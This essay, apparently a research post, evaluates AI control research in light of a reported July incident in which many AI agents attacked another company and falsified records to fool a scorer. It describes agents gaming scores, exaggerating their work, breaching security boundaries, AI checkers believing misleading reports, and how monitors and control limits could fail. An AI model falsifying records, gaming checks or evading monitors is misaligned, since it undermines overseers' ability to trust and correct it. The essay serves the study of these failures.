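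The agents' motive differed from the one control researchers had concentrated on. They wanted a passing score, and METR describes no long-term plan to gain power. They cooperated partly because they thought the group's research would be useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. In every case METR saw where they reasoned about altering records, they were trying to fool the scorer, not a person. On Lakatos's test, control researchers deserve credit for predicting the behaviour but not the motive.

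Control research deserves only limited credit even for predicting the behaviour. Predictions that a programme's rivals would not have made impressed Lakatos most, and many computer security specialists who have never worried about scheming would have expected an accident like this one. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argues that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack entirely. She thinks talk of autonomous models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility.

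Khlaaf also denies that the models had any intent, which is hard to reconcile with the reasoning METR quotes. But her simpler explanation of the failure may be right. OpenAI says the models were operating under reduced safeguards, and METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of how well the safeguards worked. The attack is therefore much better evidence about how agents behave than about whether control researchers know how to stop them.

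Greenblatt came closer to predicting the motive. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which he published three months before the attack, describes AI systems that try to appear successful, sometimes at the expense of everything else. They exaggerate what they have done, play down problems, and often cheat on very hard tasks. He did not think they had coherent hidden goals. He mentioned AIs sometimes violating security boundaries to complete a task, though he had seen relatively little of that himself. He was right about the kind of misbehaviour, but his description would not have led a reader to expect hundreds of agents attacking another company.

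Greenblatt based the essay mostly on his own experience using Anthropic's models for difficult work, rather than on control experiments. A strict follower of Lakatos might say that control researchers were catching up with facts found elsewhere. But the essay also contains forecasts that people can check. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer a main obstacle to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. He thought similar misbehaviour would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the answer. The one-year forecasts make April 2027 a natural date for a review.

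### Whether scheming was too narrow a target

The July attack supports planning for misbehaviour before its motive is known. A company that had prepared only for accidents and honest mistakes would not have expected agents to falsify records. The agents weren't thinking about humans, but the falsifications still threatened human oversight because investigators read much the same records that the agents expected the scorer to read. A safeguard that would stop a patient schemer should usually stop a less careful agent too.

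"Usually" matters here because evaluators can't test everything. If they spend all their time on a patient schemer that might make one well-hidden attempt, they may never find out whether their monitors can handle agents like the ones in July, which made a great many attempts and hid them badly.

In his January 2025 reply to *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris had said that control would address some threats other than scheming as a special case. Control researchers who say the same after July are therefore not simply changing their story. But Shlegeris didn't say which threats he meant, and almost any incident would be consistent with such a general statement.

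Control researchers could take monitors developed to catch imitation schemers, predict how many of the July agents those monitors would have caught and how early, and then run them on the records. If the monitors did well, that would be a novel fact in Lakatos's sense, since nobody designed them with these agents in mind. If they did badly, that would show that preparing for the worst case had left a gap. Either result would be more informative than further argument about what "control" was meant to cover.

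The case that the focus on scheming was too narrow is much stronger for research than for security. Greenblatt's April essay links to Wentworth's essay about slop and makes a similar complaint. Greenblatt writes that AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially on tasks that are hard to check. He expects this to hurt safety research more than capabilities research. Control, as Shlegeris defines it, does not cover this problem.

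Slop can also weaken control itself, because one AI's check of another's work can fail even when neither is scheming. People often use such checks, and Greenblatt found that the checker sometimes believed misleading reports that a task had succeeded. This occasionally happened even when he had told the checker to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. He attributed this to a mix of gullibility in the checker and exaggeration in the report.

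Greenblatt thinks the two problems are connected in the long run. Developers who punish the misbehaviour they notice may select for models whose misbehaviour is harder to notice, including schemers. An AI that cares about its score could also become dangerous without becoming a schemer, if it learned to pursue the score over longer periods and by more ambitious means. On this view, preparing for scheming is still reasonable, but companies may face the other problem first.

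### What others have adopted

The companies' response looks at first like a clear success for control research. In August, OpenAI said it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. For two weeks, it had paused one kind of training on the latest models it planned to release while it tested and hardened their training environments and extended monitoring. In September, it said that safety cases should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

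A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Older safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases, and control researchers helped bring them to AI. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, including Shlegeris, sketched how a company might argue that its AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. The company could argue that the AI is unable to scheme, that it couldn't do catastrophic harm by scheming, or that control measures would stop it. Evidence of alignment could support any of these arguments.

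By September 2026, OpenAI was asking for roughly the kind of arguments that control researchers had proposed two years earlier. But it had just had a serious accident, so this is weak evidence that the research persuaded it. It would be stronger evidence if a company changed its plans because of a control evaluation before anything had gone wrong.

Calling something a safety case doesn't guarantee that it meets the standard other industries expect. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the AI safety community's work on safety cases with long-established practice in those industries and finds significant limitations in the community's work. A progressive field should be able to use this criticism, since it comes from people who share its aim and have more experience with safety cases.

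The usual safety case, which covers a product about to be released, would also not have covered the research model that mainly drove the July attack, because OpenAI used that model only internally. OpenAI's promise to cover every stage of training addresses this gap, provided that the company applies the same standard to models the public never sees.

None of the three parts of OpenAI's safety case requires answering a foundational question. A company could train a model to behave well, contain it and monitor it, then write a sound argument that this model is safe enough in this setting. It could do this for every model it builds and still not know how to verify the goals of a superintelligence. The approach is sensible for today's systems, but its adoption is weak evidence of whether anyone will take up the questions that control researchers deferred.

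### Wider questions and missing limits

Control researchers have asked more varied questions since 2024. Shlegeris told Wentworth that Redwood hoped to do more on getting useful research from a scheming AI. Mallen's work on fitness seekers and Greenblatt's essay both concern AI that isn't scheming in the original sense. According to the notes for a podcast in which Redwood Research discussed the attack, Greenblatt's appendix describes five possible worlds, including "Slopolis" and "Hackistan" as well as "Schemeria". The podcast also covered why control measures had failed to catch or prevent the attack, a question a defensive field would prefer to avoid.

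Researchers have also looked outside the field. In *Control & Computer Security*, a conversation with Shlegeris, Kelly (2025) draws on his career as an FBI agent to describe how organisations deal with disloyal employees. He notes that testing people by tempting them to misbehave raises legal and ethical problems, including entrapment, whereas testing computer systems by attacking them works well. Control researchers have an advantage here because they can set traps for an AI far more freely than an employer can for its staff.

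It's healthy for a field to ask about more threats, but claiming that its methods work on stronger AI requires separate evidence. There are some signs that the claims made for control are drifting toward stronger AI. Shlegeris wrote that control techniques probably reduce the risk from models that are "moderately superintelligent", though he added that he wasn't sure what that meant. A year earlier, he and Greenblatt had excluded arbitrarily powerful AI from the scope of control. Redwood Research now introduces control with a definition that sets no upper limit on the AI's ability. By 2026, speakers at the field's conference were discussing how to contain a superintelligence.

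An introductory page leaves out many things, and Shlegeris was candid about the vagueness of his claim. It is also reasonable to study whether control extends further than people first thought. The sign of narrowing would be research papers that report a safeguard's success without specifying how capable an AI it should work for. Readers can easily check for this, and it would be a good thing for reviewers to ask about in every new paper.

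### Tests from outside

Redwood's later studies use test environments called BashArena, BashBench and LinuxArena. Shared environments let researchers compare results, which is a good sign on Kuhn's account. But researchers could also improve on the same tests for years without learning whether the tests resemble anything outside them.

Two kinds of outside evidence became available in 2026. One was ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model that could work on a task for a long time, and saw failures that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access, designed new tests around the failures, added monitoring of the model's work as a whole, and then restored limited access. It learned from an important gap in its tests and corrected it, much as Kuhn's astronomer would have done.

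The other was investigation by outsiders. The Decoder reports that METR has recorded dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones examined for motive, ideally by independent researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 on the institute's own scale for loss of control. If several organisations rate incidents on published scales, control researchers will find it harder to redefine failure in their own favour.

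Still, the investigation in July and August was not fully independent. OpenAI chose the dates it would cover and could remove information that wasn't public. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. METR also admits that while drafting the report it was conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. One of the three investigators was Greenblatt, a founder of control research. He was well qualified, and the report isn't flattering to anybody, but control research can't rely on its founders to judge whether it has gone wrong.

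These incidents test control only partially, because the agents weren't schemers. Outside attackers such as the UK institute's new Control Red Team can help test the rest. If Redwood's safeguards hold up against people who didn't help design them and are free to publish a failure, that will be stronger evidence than good results in Redwood's own environments.

### What new recruits learn

The evidence about recruits is mostly anecdotal. Wentworth says he wrote his criticism only because people asked him to, and that he seldom sees anything useful come of such arguments. One reader guessed that most of the benefit goes to observers who are deciding what to work on, and another said the essay helped with that decision. A newcomer who reads the same forums will therefore encounter hostile but well-argued versions of the deferred questions early.

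People who enter the field by other routes may not encounter these concerns. A security engineer hired after an incident could spend years improving a company's monitors without hearing of slop, or of Shimi's warning about settling a field's assumptions too early. She might still do excellent work, and her employer might not care that she hadn't heard of them. But if most people in the field were like her, probably nobody would notice when its assumptions stopped being true.

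Anyone who runs a training course or a control team can easily check whether the field has narrowed. After a year, they can ask each new researcher what would still be unsolved if control worked perfectly, who is working on it, and what result would persuade her to leave control research. If most of the researchers have no answer, the field has narrowed, however good their evaluations are.

### Knowing when to leave

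Greenblatt and Shlegeris have discussed since the beginning how much more capable the strongest systems can be than their trusted checkers before control fails. In episode 27 of the podcast AXRP (2024), they talked about which AIs are controllable and whether an AI could unpredictably become uncontrollable.

Control researchers have since defined the limit more carefully, as the highest level of capability at which control still works. A company passes this limit if the AI becomes able to defeat the safeguards, or if the safeguards become so expensive that the AI's work is no longer worth the cost. Having a definition in advance is useful, but it doesn't tell a company what to measure, and people haven't agreed on how they would recognise the limit.

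Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI could still identify the model behind the July attack and control access to it, and that a model nobody could find or switch off would be a different and harder problem. If that happened, it would be unmistakable evidence that a company should give up on control, but the evidence would come too late.

An earlier sign is how often trusted checkers miss planted misbehaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they miss 5% of planted attempts with a company's first model, 10% with its second and 20% with its third. If the company had decided beforehand never to rely on checkers that miss more than 15%, it should see from the first two results that the third model will probably exceed that limit. It can then stop before training the third model, or at least before using it. A rising miss rate would be hard to dismiss, even though the method won't catch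 a sudden jump in ability and a model that does badly on purpose could make the figures look better than they are.

The number of agents matters as well as their ability, so a limit based only on the AI's intelligence would be incomplete. If safeguards stop 99% of harmful attempts and 700 agents each make one independent attempt, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeds. The safeguards would also stop about 693 attempts, so the company would almost certainly know that something was wrong, and the outcome would depend on how quickly it could stop the rest.

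The July investigation gives a hint of how the gap between checkers and systems might look in practice. The records were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They searched for falsified records using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been testing when the attack took place. They later found several falsifications that this search had missed, and could not rule out others. The agents under investigation had made little effort to deceive human investigators. Six days is not long, and a company could do better with more time and tools designed for the job. But if a well-funded team still couldn't say with confidence what the agents had done after months of work on a similar incident, that would be strong evidence that the limit was close.

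Cost can be another condition for reviewing the choice. Redwood's early guess that safeguards would take about 10% of a company's resources is specific enough to compare with real budgets. If that share rises steeply with each model, companies will probably drop safeguards before the safeguards fail.

Reaching the limit should have different consequences for companies and researchers. A company should stop using models it can't control and keep the safeguards on its weaker ones. A researcher has less reason to keep improving methods that no longer apply to the systems that matter most, and should consider moving to the deferred questions or to the case for a pause. She may need to act earlier than the company does, because becoming useful in a new field takes time.

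Control researchers disagree even about this. Some think that a responsible company with only a short lead should keep building stronger AI for a while after its control has become doubtful, and save its time for a later stage when AI can do more of the safety work. They may be right that time is worth more then. But passing the limit would then not automatically stop anyone, and whoever decides whether to continue would be under great pressure to believe that the safeguards still worked. Companies should therefore set and publish the limit before they train the model, and someone outside the company should measure whether it has been passed.
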